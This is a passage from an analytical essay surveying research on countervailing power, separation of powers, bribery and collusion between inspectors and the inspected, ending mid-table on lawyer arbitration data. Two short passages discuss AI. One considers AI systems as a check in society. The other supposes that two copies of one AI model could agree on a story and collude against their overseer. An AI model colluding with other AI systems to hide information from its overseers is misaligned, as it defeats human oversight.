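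None of these experiments included customers. The profit tables took their place, and the quantity traded is the only clue to how customers would have fared. The bargainers also could not lose a sale to a competitor, which is one of the main restraints on firms outside the laboratory.

### One supplier, two shops and a chat window

Competition between buyers can protect customers in a way that depends little on the buyers' power over the supplier. Suppose a mineral spring costs nothing to run, and its owner supplies two shops in the same town. If the shops together sell *Q* crates of water, customers pay 100 − *Q* dollars a crate. Total profit is highest when the shops sell 50 crates at $50 each, which brings in $2,500. The owner could offer each shop 25 crates for a flat $1,250 and keep the whole profit.

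But neither shop can see the other's contract, so once the first shop has signed, the owner can secretly sell the second shop 37.5 crates instead of 25. The shop price falls to $37.50, and the second shop takes in $1,406.25, which is $156.25 more than under the original plan. The owner and the second shop can share that gain. The first shop gets only $937.50 for water that cost it $1,250.

A cautious shop will expect this and refuse to pay $1,250. The owner stops being tempted to make a secret side deal only when each shop receives about 33 crates. Customers then pay about $33 a crate instead of $50, because the owner cannot make a promise that the shops believe.

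*Communication in Vertical Markets* (Möllers, Normann and Snyder, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment on a market of this kind. When the supplier and the two buyers could not talk, the total quantity on offer was close to the competitive level, equivalent to about 67 crates at the spring. When the supplier could chat privately with each buyer, the quantity fell about halfway to the monopoly level. When all three could chat together, it fell almost all the way, particularly in the later rounds. When players could choose between private and open chat, the quantity was between these two results.

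Nothing anyone wrote in the chat was enforceable, but buyers still became more willing to accept offers, because a supplier could explain both buyers' deals and the market price that would follow. With open chat, they accepted 92 per cent of offers. Deals sometimes broke down when a player tried to secure the whole market for one buyer. Nobody could hold the supplier to such a promise, so the firms ended up producing more than they would have liked, and customers paid lower prices.

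The buyers took almost all the extra profit from open chat, while the supplier's profit barely changed. Möllers and colleagues attribute this to bargaining, which became possible once the buyers could reply. Without chat, the supplier made take-it-or-leave-it offers. Customers would have paid close to the monopoly price.

### Size and the ability to switch

Prescription drugs provide a good field test of whether a buyer's size matters by itself, because a patent gives the supplier a monopoly that later expires. *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals* (Ellison and Snyder, 2010) compared the prices that different American buyers paid for 132 antibiotics between 1992 and 1996. While a drug is under patent, a drugstore that receives a prescription for it has to stock that drug or lose the sale. After the patent expires and several companies make generic copies, the drugstore can choose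 among them.

Chains of four or more drugstores and smaller independent drugstores face the same rules, so comparing them isolates the effect of size. Hospitals differ because they can decide which drugs their doctors prescribe. A hospital can tell the maker of the impotence drug Cialis that it will buy Viagra instead, and put only Viagra on its *formulary*, the list of drugs that its doctors may prescribe. A drugstore cannot rewrite a customer's prescription. Ellison and Snyder's estimates are as follows:

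| Type of drug | Chains compared with independent drugstores | Hospitals compared with all drugstores |
|---|---|---|
| Brand under patent | 0.2% more, not statistically significant | 8% less |
| Brand with generic competitors | 0.3% less | 33% less |
| Generic with one maker | 1.7% less, marginally significant | 15% less |
| Generic with several makers | 0.3% less, not statistically significant | 15% less |

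Being large did not get the chains lower prices from suppliers with patents, and it got them only very slightly lower prices from other suppliers. Where several companies made the same generic drug, competition may already have pushed the price so low that a large buyer could not lower it further. Hospitals got much larger discounts, especially on brand-name drugs they could replace with generics.

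The comparison between hospitals and drugstores is harder to interpret than the one between drugstores. Ellison and Snyder did not know how large the hospitals were. Drugstores, like hospitals, can switch between several makers of one generic, so the ability to switch doesn't explain the hospitals' 15 per cent discount in the table's last row. Drugstores may avoid switching because regular customers complain when their pills change shape or colour, but Ellison and Snyder doubted that this could explain so large a difference. Their data left out secret rebates, which probably made the hospitals' real discounts even larger.

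Evidence from other markets also suggests that having alternative suppliers matters more than size. A 2008 British inquiry into groceries, cited by Ellison and Snyder, found that large retailers got discounts on store-brand goods, which many suppliers could make, but not on suppliers' own brands. Ellison and Snyder also cite Sorensen's 2003 study of hospitals and insurers, which found that large insurers got small discounts, while insurers that could send patients to cheaper hospitals got larger ones.

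These discounts all went to buyers, and patients may not have shared in them. Earlier studies of formularies generally found that restricting the choice of drugs reduced drug spending but not total healthcare spending, because patients received other kinds of care instead. Patients may also object to the restriction itself, since buyers win the discount by threatening to withhold a drug that some patients would have preferred.

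### Hospitals and health insurers

A hospital group gains bargaining power when an insurer would struggle to sell policies without it. In *Countervailing Market Power and Hospital Competition* (2020), Barrette, Gowrisankaran and Town measured this power by estimating from patients' choices of hospital how much they valued access to each group. Using the prices that three large American insurers paid for more than 2.25 million admissions between 2011 and 2014, they tested whether hospital groups with more bargaining power charged higher prices, and whether the effect depended on how few insurers dominated the area.

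Barrette and colleagues calculated that a typical hospital merger would raise prices less where insurers were more concentrated. They based the calculation on the average increase in bargaining power from 23 earlier mergers. Where insurer concentration was at the 25th percentile, such a merger would raise hospital prices by 4.3 per cent. At the 75th percentile, it would raise them by only 0.97 per cent. On an average price of about $12,500 per admission, those increases come to roughly $540 and $120.

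This is among the better evidence for Galbraith's theory, but it doesn't establish that concentrated insurers paid less overall. The estimates concern how much more a stronger hospital group could charge than a weaker one. For a hospital group of median strength, the fitted price was somewhat higher where insurers were more concentrated, and it was lower only for considerably stronger groups. The estimates of general price levels were imprecise, so the difference at the median may not be real. But an insurer with few competitors might well have less reason to resist a high price if it can recover the cost from policyholders.

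Barrette and colleagues did not observe the premiums that policyholders paid. Ho and Lee (2017) examined premiums in *Insurer Competition in Health Care Markets*, using a model based on detailed Californian data on admissions, claims and enrolment. They simulated removing one insurer from consumers' choices. The remaining insurers would be in a stronger position against hospitals but face less competition for customers.

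Premiums typically rose in these simulations, and consumers were worse off. Hospital prices rose by as much as 10 per cent in some markets and fell by as much as 10 per cent in others. Premiums could still fall when a small insurer disappeared, if an employer negotiated effectively with the remaining insurers. Those insurers might get lower hospital prices, but the employer had to push them to share the savings.

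### Discounts that can raise the patient's bill

In the American market for prescription drugs, middlemen called *pharmacy benefit managers* negotiate rebates from drug companies on behalf of health insurers. They are meant to provide countervailing power. Because they act for many insurers at once, they can demand better terms than a small insurer could get alone. But they may also earn more when rebates are larger, which would give them a reason to seek large rebates as well as a low final cost for the drug.

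*Do Middlemen Raise Drug Costs?* (Che, 2025) shows how this can hurt a patient with an example based on the blood thinner Eliquis. Suppose its list price is $100, the patient pays 10 per cent of that, and the drug companies pay the insurer a 60 per cent rebate. The patient pays $10, the insurer pays $30 after the rebate, and the drug companies receive $40. If the list price rises to $200 and the rebate to 80 per cent, the drug companies still receive $40 and the insurer's cost falls to $20, but the patient's payment doubles to $20.

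Actual prices have followed a similar pattern. From 2012 to 2019, rebates on insulin and newer blood thinners rose by 30 to 50 percentage points as a share of the drugs' price, while list prices roughly doubled. In 2019, a 30-day supply of Eliquis had a list price of $440 in the United States and $162 in Switzerland. But after a rebate of almost 60 per cent, the drug companies received about as much from an American sale as from a Swiss one. The middlemen seem to have won real concessions, while patients who paid a percentage of the list price paid more.

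Those patients might still have gained if insurers had used the rebates to lower premiums. Che's data did not settle how far insurers did this, so Che built a model of the market for blood thinners in Medicare's drug programme, which mainly covers older people, and used it to simulate several reforms:

| Simulated reform | Main effects |
|---|---|
| Insurers negotiate their own rebates | Little change overall, but small insurers get worse terms |
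| Nobody may negotiate rebates | List prices fall by about 20%, and consumers gain up to $20 per person a year |
| Insurers must pass rebates on at the pharmacy counter | Patients pay about 25% less for the drugs, and consumers gain $22 to $25 |
| Medicare negotiates prices directly, without rebates | Consumers gain $3 to $29 |

The widest range, in the last row, depends on whether insurers already use rebates to lower premiums. If they do, consumers lose that benefit when the rebates disappear. For comparison, the average premium was about $30 a month.

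In the model, removing the middlemen does not help patients much, because large insurers would negotiate similar rebates and charge patients in the same way. Passing the rebates on to patients at the pharmacy counter helps a great deal, raising the total gain to society, counting companies as well as consumers, by about $6 per person a year. Having Medicare bargain for all its patients, which creates a far stronger buyer, raises the total by about $7. If the model is right, most of the benefit comes from getting the discount to the patient, and making the buyer more powerful adds little. But the figures are simulated and cover only one class of drugs, so the comparison may not hold elsewhere.

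### American trucking before and after 1980

In American trucking, powerful workers and powerful employers could both profit at their customers' expense. For decades, federal regulation made it hard for new companies to enter interstate trucking. It also let existing companies agree on freight rates through joint bureaus that Congress had exempted from antitrust law. The Teamsters union negotiated drivers' wages with many of the large trucking companies at once.

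A trucking company in this position had less reason than most employers to resist a wage increase, because its rivals would be paying similar wages and customers could not easily switch to a cheaper newcomer. Workers did strike, but businesses that shipped goods by truck were likely to bear much of the cost of a settlement.

Regulators began to loosen trucking rules in the late 1970s, and Congress opened the industry much further with the Motor Carrier Act of 1980. Many new companies entered, often with non-union drivers. Inflation-adjusted freight rates fell, and unionised drivers lost part of their wage advantage over non-union drivers. The fall in both suggests that the union had been sharing in the gains from restricted competition, as Stigler's objection to Galbraith implies. A recession in the early 1980s also pushed down rates and wages, so deregulation did not cause the whole decline.

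The old arrangement gave many drivers a good living, which Galbraith might have counted in its favour. Customers got help from new competitors, which weakened both the union and the companies.

### What the law contributed

Strong firms can also harm outsiders by failing to agree. *The curse of antitrust facing bilateral monopoly* (Shastitko, Ménard and Pavlova, 2018) describes a dispute between two Russian companies. RUSAL, an aluminium producer, was the dominant buyer of a type of coal tar pitch it needed for smelting. Magnitogorsk Iron and Steel Works was a major supplier because its coke ovens produced the pitch as a by-product.

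In 2015 the two companies could not agree on a price, and the steelmaker accused RUSAL of using its market power to impose harsh terms. The Russian antitrust authority found that RUSAL had abused its position. It also found that the steelmaker had made an emergency halt to pitch production because it could not quickly sell the pitch to anyone else. Shastitko and colleagues argue that a lasting deadlock could have threatened aluminium and coke production across Russia. The authority told the companies to settle and threatened to intervene directly if they didn't, and they reached an agreement.

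The two companies depended on each other and had a great deal to lose from a breakdown, but that had not been enough to produce a deal. The authority only had to make continued disagreement riskier for both companies, and did not have to set the price itself.

Public pressure can restrain prices even when no authority steps in. In Che's model, the prices of blood thinners make sense only if drug companies keep them down because they fear public anger and government action. Without that fear, list prices might be around ten times as high. Congressional investigations into the prices of insulin and the hepatitis drug Sovaldi suggest that the fear is reasonable. If the estimate is even roughly right, this outside pressure saves patients much more than any rebate a middleman negotiates.

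The law was present in the other cases too. Courts could enforce the contracts between hospitals and insurers, patents determined when drugstores could switch, and regulators protected the trucking companies until Congress changed the rules. In the laboratory, the experimenters enforced the deals players signed. None of this evidence shows how well opposed powers would protect anyone if they could break their agreements, ignore a regulator or rewrite the rules.

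### Where customers gained

Whether buyers won a concession and whether they passed it on depended on different things. Hospitals got cheaper antibiotics largely because they could refuse a particular brand, which drugstore chains, despite their size, usually could not do. But customers benefited from a buyer's bargain only if something forced the buyer to share it. An employer negotiating premiums did this in Ho and Lee's simulations, and a rule about the price at the counter did it in Che's. New trucking companies had the same effect by giving shippers another choice.

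Customers in the spring-water market were better off because the firms could not trust one another. They lost that protection when the firms could talk openly, even though the firms had not merged or signed a binding agreement to restrict sales.

Most of these studies measured prices or quantities, and only a few tracked whether savings reached the final customer. They provide much less evidence about harms that do not appear in a price. A hospital that drops a drug from its formulary may get an excellent discount on the replacement, but wholesale price data do not show whether its patients recovered as well.

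## When dividing authority protects citizens

The hospitals, drug companies and trucking firms all bargained under laws that someone else could enforce. A constitution has to restrain the people who make and enforce those laws, and there is no stronger authority to enforce it against them. The usual method is the *separation of powers*, which divides government among bodies such as a legislature, an executive and courts, and gives each some ability to stop the others.

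*The Federalist 51* (Madison, 1788) is the best-known defence of dividing authority. James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, wrote it as a newspaper essay urging New Yorkers to ratify the document. He thought written limits on each branch of government would not hold by themselves, so the branches had to be designed to keep one another in place.

### Madison's premises

"Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," Madison wrote. His argument works only if officeholders are ambitious and their ambitions depend on the power of their own office. Each must also have the means to resist the others, and their interests must differ so that they don't combine. Under these conditions, a president who tries to take over the powers of Congress will face people who would lose by it and can prevent it.

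Madison admitted that a constitution cannot give every branch an equal power of self-defence, because in an elected government the legislature will always be the strongest. To offset this, he proposed splitting the legislature into two chambers, elected in different ways, and strengthening the executive. But he hesitated to give the president an absolute veto, because a president might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in a crisis.

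Differing interests also have to be arranged. Madison wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the other branches or setting their pay. A judge whose salary the legislature could cut would be independent in name only. Madison made an exception for appointing judges, because the job needs special qualifications and because judges with permanent posts soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them.

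Madison also argued that in a large country with many groups and sects, a majority could seldom unite around anything except justice and the general good. If Rhode Island stood alone, he thought, one faction could easily take over and oppress everyone else. A harmful coalition is harder to form among many independent interests, much as a cartel is harder to hold together among many firms.

Ambition may not lead politicians to defend the institution they serve in. A senator's career may depend far more on voters, donors and party leaders than on how powerful the Senate is, so an ambitious senator could benefit from helping a president take powers away from it.

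Even if every premise holds, it follows only that no branch will take over the others. Two branches could defend their powers against each other while both exploit the public. Madison called dependence on the people the "primary controul" on government and treated rivalry between the branches as an extra precaution.

### Two keys to one treasury

*Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, a 1997 paper by the economists Persson, Roland and Tabellini, models how elections and rivalry work together. In the model, officials want to use public office to enrich themselves, and elections are the voters' main way of stopping them. A simplified version with round numbers shows the reasoning.

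In a hypothetical small country, the government can tax at most $100 million a year, and one official controls both taxes and spending. The voters cannot stop the official from taking money. They can only promise to re-elect the official if he or she takes no more than a certain amount, and to dismiss the official otherwise. The official values each year in office at 90 per cent of the year before.

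An official who grabs everything gets $100 million once and is out of a job. An official who takes $10 million every year can look forward to 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, which adds up to $100 million. So $10 million a year is the least that the voters can allow. If they allowed only $5 million, the official would do better to empty the treasury and leave. (An official who cared only half as much about each following year would have to be allowed $50 million, so elections work badly on people who don't expect to stay.)

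Now the country divides the job between two officials, each of whom can draw on the treasury without asking the other. Either could empty it, so each needs $10 million a year not to, and the citizens lose $20 million a year instead of $10 million. Economists call this a *common-pool problem*, after shared fishing grounds that crews empty because another crew may catch any fish they leave behind.

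Requiring agreement can reverse the result if the two officials want different things. Suppose an executive sets the total tax, a legislature decides how to spend it, and no money moves until both have acted. Only the legislature could keep the proceeds of a higher tax, but it cannot raise the tax itself. The executive would gain nothing from a higher tax and would anger voters, so it raises only what public services cost. If they cost $40 million, the legislature never has access to much more than that, and about $4.4 million a year is enough to stop it from stealing the money.

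This protection disappears if the legislature can buy the executive's cooperation. Suppose it offers the executive half the takings in return for a tax of $100 million. This is a *side payment*, a transfer or favour given in exchange for cooperation or silence. Together the two branches would gain more by looting the country than by staying in office, unless the voters allowed them a combined $10 million a year.

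| Who controls the money | What voters must let officials take each year |
|---|---|
| One official | $10 million |
| Two officials, each able to draw on the treasury alone | $20 million |
| An executive sets the tax and a legislature spends it | About $4.4 million, plus the executive's salary |
| The same executive and legislature, colluding | $10 million |

Collusion therefore leaves citizens where they were with a single official, which is still better than having two officials who act separately. But the officials must trust each other to collude, because once the executive has raised the tax, the legislature could keep all of it. As with the owner of the mineral spring and the two shops, the public gains when the parties don't believe each other's promises.

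*Separation of Powers and Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1996), an earlier version of the work, warns about collusion in parliamentary systems, where the rules for appointing the government have to be designed to prevent it. It adds that dividing authority has another benefit, because it can reveal information that officials have and voters lack.

Separating powers has drawbacks even when nobody colludes. It can make it hard for officials to agree on public projects as well as on stealing. *Comparative Politics and Public Finance* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) uses a companion model to compare a parliamentary system with a presidential one that separates powers more clearly. In the model, the parliamentary system wastes more money but comes closer to providing enough public goods, such as roads that everybody uses.

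Voters in several Latin American countries have willingly removed checks on their presidents. One possible reason is that a rich lobby can bribe officials more cheaply if they can take little for themselves. In the example, a lobby would have to offer the single official far more than it would have to offer the legislature to make taking the bribe worth losing office.

Checks inside government may let voters judge officials less crudely. *Political Accountability Under Alternative Institutional Regimes* models presidents who may be biased towards a policy, and voters who guard against this by rewarding some decisions more than they punish others. In the model, voters rely less on this blunt method when the president needs, or can ask for, Congress's consent.

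### Permits and bribes

Persson and colleagues' two officials harmed the public when they acted separately over one pot of money. In other cases, the public benefits from having separate officials. *Corruption* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1993) offers a simple way to tell the cases apart. Two powers are *substitutes* if a person can turn to either, and *complements* if the person needs the consent of both.

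Suppose people in a town need a permit to open a market stall, and officials demand bribes for it. If the total bribe is *b* dollars, 100 − *b* people apply. A single official collects *b*(100 − *b*) dollars, which is largest when the bribe is $50. At that price, 50 people open stalls and the official makes $2,500.

Suppose the town now requires a health permit and a fire permit from different officials. If the fire official charges *f*, the health official makes the most money, *h*(100 − *h* − *f*), by charging half of 100 − *f*. The same reasoning applies to the fire official, so each charges the best amount given the other's bribe only when both charge $33.33. A stallholder then pays $66.67 in total. Only 33 people open stalls, and the officials together make $2,222, less than the single official did. This is double marginalization again, with bribes in place of markups. With *n* officials,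 the total bribe is 100*n*/(*n* + 1) dollars, so five would charge $83.33 in total.

In the final case, two officials offer the same permit, and an applicant needs it from only one of them to open a stall. If one official asks for a $50 bribe, the other can ask for $49 and take every applicant. They keep undercutting each other until the bribe reaches zero, and all 100 people open stalls. The officials could prevent this by agreeing on a price.

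Shleifer and Vishny used the model to explain why corruption could do more damage after the fall of communism than before it. Under the Soviet Communist Party, a bribe to the right official usually secured everything a person needed. In Russia in the early 1990s, a foreign investor might have to bribe ministries, local politicians and several other agencies, and any of them could block the investment. Their example of substitutes was the American passport office, where an applicant who meets a corrupt clerk can go to another clerk or office.

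The model treats a permit only as an obstacle, but a fire permit is also supposed to protect the people who shop at the market. Competition between officials protects applicants from demands for bribes, but officials could also attract applicants by skipping the inspection, which stallholders would welcome. Shoppers are safer when one careless official's approval isn't enough.

American local government has both arrangements. Neighbouring towns are substitutes, since a family that dislikes one town's taxes can move to the next, and economists have long argued that this competition makes local government more efficient. But a county, a school district and a library district may all tax the same house, and the family cannot choose among them. Berry (2008) found in *Piling On* that US counties with more overlapping governments had larger local public sectors. The difference was roughly 10 per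 cent of local revenue, according to the summary in Good Authority's *The trouble with Tiebout*.

Berry attributes this to districts overusing a shared tax base. The finding fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because places whose residents want more services may also create more districts to provide them. His book *Imperfect Union* reports that counties with strong party organisations largely escaped the problem, presumably because a party that runs several of these bodies has a reason to care about the whole tax bill.

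### An argument against separation

In *A Revisionist View of the Separation of Powers*, the economists Brennan and Hamlin (1994) used the same kind of reasoning to argue against separating powers by function, one of the most widely admired parts of liberal constitutions. They modelled voters, a legislature and an executive, and showed that this division can work systematically against the voters. When one body makes the laws and another carries them out, a citizen who wants something from government needs both. Like the dairy and the shop, each has a monopoly over its own stage and can make its own demands in return. They concluded that liberals should presume against dividing powers in this way.

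The argument against dividing authority is strong where government provides something that citizens want, such as a road or a trading permit, but much weaker where government does something *to* them. To imprison a critic lawfully, a government generally needs a legislature to make the criticism a crime, a prosecutor to bring the case and a court to convict. Each of them can refuse. Because their consents are complements, each additional one required makes it harder to imprison the critic, just as each additional approval required makes a trading permit harder to get.

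A citizen has reason to want many officials who can each issue a passport, but also to want a prison sentence to require the agreement of many officials. Some powers fit neither case neatly. A tax takes money from people and pays for things they want, which helps explain why the best arrangement for public budgets is harder to find.

The legal scholar Magill (2000) argues in *The Real Separation in Separation of Powers Law* that separating the functions of government does not by itself produce a balance of power, and that there are reasons to separate them that have nothing to do with balance. For example, legislators who also judged cases could write a rule aimed at one particular enemy. Barring them from judging cases protects that person even if the legislature is far stronger than the courts.

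### When one party holds both branches

In "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (Harvard Law Review, June 2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes challenged Madison's premise about rival interests. They argued that politicians compete mainly as members of parties, so Congress checks a president vigorously when the other party controls it and much less when the president's own party does. Congress has the same constitutional powers in both cases, but its leaders are less willing to use them against a president from their own party.

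Some of their evidence came from the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, who studied how much discretion Congress gave the executive in major laws after the Second World War. Congress tended to give less discretion when different parties controlled the two branches. David Mayhew's findings are less favourable to the theory. He found that from 1946 to 1990 Congress passed important laws and held major investigations of the executive about as often when one party controlled both branches as when control was divided.

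New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* takes the party theory further, using examples from Donald Trump's first term. It argues that none of the notable clashes it lists would have happened if one party had controlled both branches, and that even on the Supreme Court, challenges to the administration came mainly from liberal justices. Gardbaum (2017), in *Political Parties, Voting Systems, and the Separation of Powers*, argues that parties and voting systems strongly influence how concentrated power is in presidential and parliamentary systems alike. A British prime minister with a large, loyal majority may face less resistance from the legislature than an American president does, but a prime minister who depends on three coalition partners may face more.

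Defenders of the formal separation of powers give a partly moral reply. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) accepts that members of Congress often defend its powers only against presidents of the other party, but calls this a breakdown of the system and says that members should protect Congress as an institution. That may be good advice to legislators, but it concedes a lot as a defence of Madison, because his design was supposed to work without better motives.

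A more useful reply, from Elinson (2023) in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, is that the party theory underestimates conflicts within parties. In July 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers, yet three Republican senators helped defeat a health bill that Trump badly wanted. Judges also provide some support for Madison, who expected permanent posts to make them independent. In November 2020 a judge whom Trump had appointed wrote the appeals court opinion that rejected his campaign's challenge to the election result in Pennsylvania.

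These cases show that branches controlled by the same party can still check each other, but not that they do so reliably. Levinson and Pildes suggested giving the minority party in the legislature more power, for instance over investigations. Its members already have a motive to resist, and this would give them the means.

Party unity also has benefits. It helped the counties Berry studied hold down taxes, and it can get a president's programme through Congress without every committee chair demanding a favour. Unity helps citizens when separate bodies would otherwise each take a share, but harms them when one body was supposed to stop the other.

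### A constitution that includes AI

*The Digital Gorilla* proposes extending the separation of powers to whole societies, with checks and balances among the people, the state, private enterprises and certain advanced AI systems. It treats these systems as a fourth actor, without claiming that they are persons, because they already screen job applicants, decide on loans and steer what people read, with effects that once required an organisation. It tracks five kinds of power that the actors hold over one another: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical.

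The proposal does well on Madison's demand that each actor have the means to resist the others, since its map of power helps find where one no longer can. It also keeps his primary control, dependence on the people, because the people are one of the four actors and the design assumes a liberal democracy whose institutions can distribute power.

Rival interests are harder to secure. A private enterprise that trains, owns and can replace an AI system has much more influence over it than Madison would have let a legislature have over a judge. If the system does what the enterprise wants, the enterprise in effect holds two of the four positions, like a party that controls both Congress and the presidency. If the system pursues its own goals, it is independent, but nothing ensures that those goals oppose the enterprise's in a way that helps the public. In Persson and colleagues' model, voters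 could make rivalry useful because they could dismiss officials who wanted to stay in office. An AI system may not care about staying in use, and the public may have no power to remove it.

Whether joint consent protects citizens also depends on which decisions require it. Governments already use AI in policing and in deciding who gets benefits. If an official and an AI system must both agree before the government cuts off someone's benefits, either one can prevent a mistaken cutoff. But requiring both to agree before payments start makes wrongful refusals more likely, because either one can block a valid claim.

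## How watchdogs and representatives come to collude

In Persson and colleagues' model, the executive protects taxpayers until the legislature offers it half the takings. An inspector can receive a similar offer and may find it harder to refuse, because often only the inspector knows what the inspection found.

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (a 1985 working paper, published in a journal in 1986) set out the standard model of such collusion. A principal employs an agent to do some work and a supervisor to watch the agent. The supervisor produces only information. Tirole's examples include a shareholder, a manager and a worker, and a restaurant owner, a maître d' and a waiter.

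### The price of silence

Suppose a worker makes batches of machine parts, and an engineer tests a sample from each batch. The factory's owner can count the parts but cannot tell good ones from bad. If the worker and the engineer could not secretly exchange money or favors, the owner could pay the engineer a fixed salary, which gives the engineer no reason to lie, and base the worker's pay on the engineer's reports.

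If the worker can secretly pay the engineer, the fixed salary makes the engineer cheap to bribe. Suppose the worker loses a $100 bonus whenever the engineer reports faults. The engineer earns the same either way, so even a small favour from the worker may be enough to get a report of no faults.

The owner can respond by paying the engineer for each report of faults. To set the reward, the owner has to work out the most the worker could offer for silence. Tirole expected most side payments to take forms other than money, and a favour often costs the giver more than it is worth to the recipient. If 30 per cent of the value is lost, a worker who gives up the full $100 can deliver only $70 to the engineer, so the reward must be at least $70. If it were $60, the worker could spend $90 on a favour worth $63 to the engineer, and both would do better than under an honest report.

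*Collusion et information asymétrique* (Laffont, 1997) states this condition in general form and draws three remedies from it. The principal can pay more for reports, reduce what the agent stands to lose, or make side payments more costly. In the factory, halving the bonus would halve the necessary reward to $35, but it would also give the worker less reason to make good parts. Imposing a heavier penalty, the usual response to bad work, makes it more expensive to keep the inspector honest. If the worker stood to lose $1,000, the owner would have to pay $700 for a report.

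Side payments are harder to arrange when people don't know each other well enough to trust a secret promise. Tirole thought this might explain why organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants from post to post. As evidence that familiarity matters, he cited the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a French accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly. Foremen there usually sided with the workers, so managers found it very hard to learn from them what was happening on the shop floor.

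The $70 reward works only if the engineer can hide a fault but cannot invent one. An engineer who could fake faults could collect $70 by accusing an innocent worker, or demand a favour for not doing so. In this version of the model, the supervisor therefore needs evidence the principal can verify.

In Tirole's own, bleaker version of the factory example, side payments keep their full value, the worker and the engineer make their deal before the work begins, and the owner sees only that some parts have arrived. The pair will hide faults if reporting them loses them money, and they have a reason to produce faults if it earns them money. The owner can't learn anything from the engineer at any price and would do better not to hire one. The engineer becomes useful again if the owner can observe something else related to quality, such as how many parts customers send back, and can tie the engineer's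 pay to it.

An agent can also pay a supervisor not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model. In the factory, suppose one batch in ten is faulty, nobody knows which in advance, and testing a batch takes effort that the engineer values at $2. With a $70 reward, testing brings the engineer $7 on average, or $5 after the effort. The worker expects to lose $10 a batch and can offer a favour that costs $8 and is worth $5.60 to the engineer, who will take it. To prevent this, the owner has to raise the reward to $90. The extra $20 is the $2 of effort divided by the one-in-ten chance of finding a fault, so the problem is worst where inspection takes a lot of effort and rarely finds anything.

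### What colluders hide from each other

So far, the engineer has known exactly what silence was worth to the worker. *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Laffont, 1997) studies colluders who keep secrets from each other. Those secrets can make their side deals fail, just as private information can make honest bargains between buyers and sellers fail.

For example, the worker might stand to lose either $60 or $100 if faults are reported, with equal chances, and only the worker knows which. The owner offers the engineer $20 for reporting faults. An engineer who knew the worker's loss could always get more than that for silence, either $42 or $70. An engineer who doesn't know it has to guess how large a favour to ask for. Asking for one that costs the worker $60 always succeeds and brings in $42. Asking for one that costs $100 brings in $70 half the time, and otherwise the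 engineer reports the faults and collects $20, for an average of $45. The engineer therefore asks for the larger favour, and half of the faults are reported even though the reward is much smaller than either bribe.

Laffont thought such obstacles gave some hope that collusion is less serious than one might fear, but they weaken as the colluders get to know each other. Earlier theory had oddly concluded that a principal does best when its agents know a great deal about one another, because it can question them separately and punish them if their answers differ. Laffont argued that this oddity disappears once collusion is taken into account, because agents who know one another well can also agree on a story more easily. If they pool what they know, the principal finds them very expensive to control. Two copies of one AI model, each able to predict the other's answers, might be close to that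 extreme.

Agents who inspect each other can collude even more easily. Laffont describes a model, developed with Meleu, in which each of two agents may discover something the other wants to hide. If only one has a secret, it must bribe the other to keep quiet and risk getting caught. If both do, they can agree in a single telephone call to keep each other's secrets. The principal may do better if it stops using one of them as an inspector. In the waterworks example, where two companies' systems took turns as planner and critic, the council could refuse to let any system review a rival that might later review it.

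Splitting inspection between two independent supervisors, each covering a different aspect of the work, can also make collusion more costly. Laffont calls this argument an informational theory of the separation of powers. He also cites Kofman and Lawarée on why a principal might add an outside supervisor who knows less than the internal one but has not been captured by the inspected firm.

### Who chooses the auditor

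From 1996, industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat with a high potential to pollute had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so it could easily reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it. The safeguards looked strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports.

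In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors apparently did not take all the readings they reported.

With the regulator's help, the researchers tested a different arrangement for two years at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half of the plants and made four changes there:

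- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors from a common pool at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees.
- They sent staff from independent engineering colleges to recheck a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

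At the plants that kept the old system, auditors reported only 7 per cent of readings for airborne particles as above the legal limit. When the engineering colleges measured the same emissions, 59 per cent were above it. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was complying with the law. The new arrangement cut such false readings by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so better incentives, and not just better auditors, must have caused much of the improvement.

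The plants responded by polluting less, which also benefited people who had no part in the audits. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because of cleaner waste water, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator set penalties: it kept the harshest for plants far above the limits, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

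The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the treated plants got all of them. But reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. Even if auditors earn more, a plant can still pay them to lie when nobody rechecks their work. Rechecking isn't enough either if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency continues to bring in business. The reform also needed a regulator that acted on what it learned. This one had penalized about one plant in ten by cutting off its electricity or another utility in the year before the experiment.

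### Lawyers on opposite sides

A lawyer's job is to serve one side against the other, so too much cooperation between opposing lawyers looks suspicious. But clients can also lose when their lawyers fight as hard as they can.

Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*, studied pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their police and fire unions from 1978 to 1995. In each dispute the town and the union both proposed a pay rise, and an arbitrator had to choose one proposal or the other without compromise. In 814 cases, the researchers knew which sides had hired lawyers:

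| Who had a lawyer | Cases | Employer won |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 61 | 41% |
| Union only | 253 | 19% |
| Employer only | 79 | 71% |
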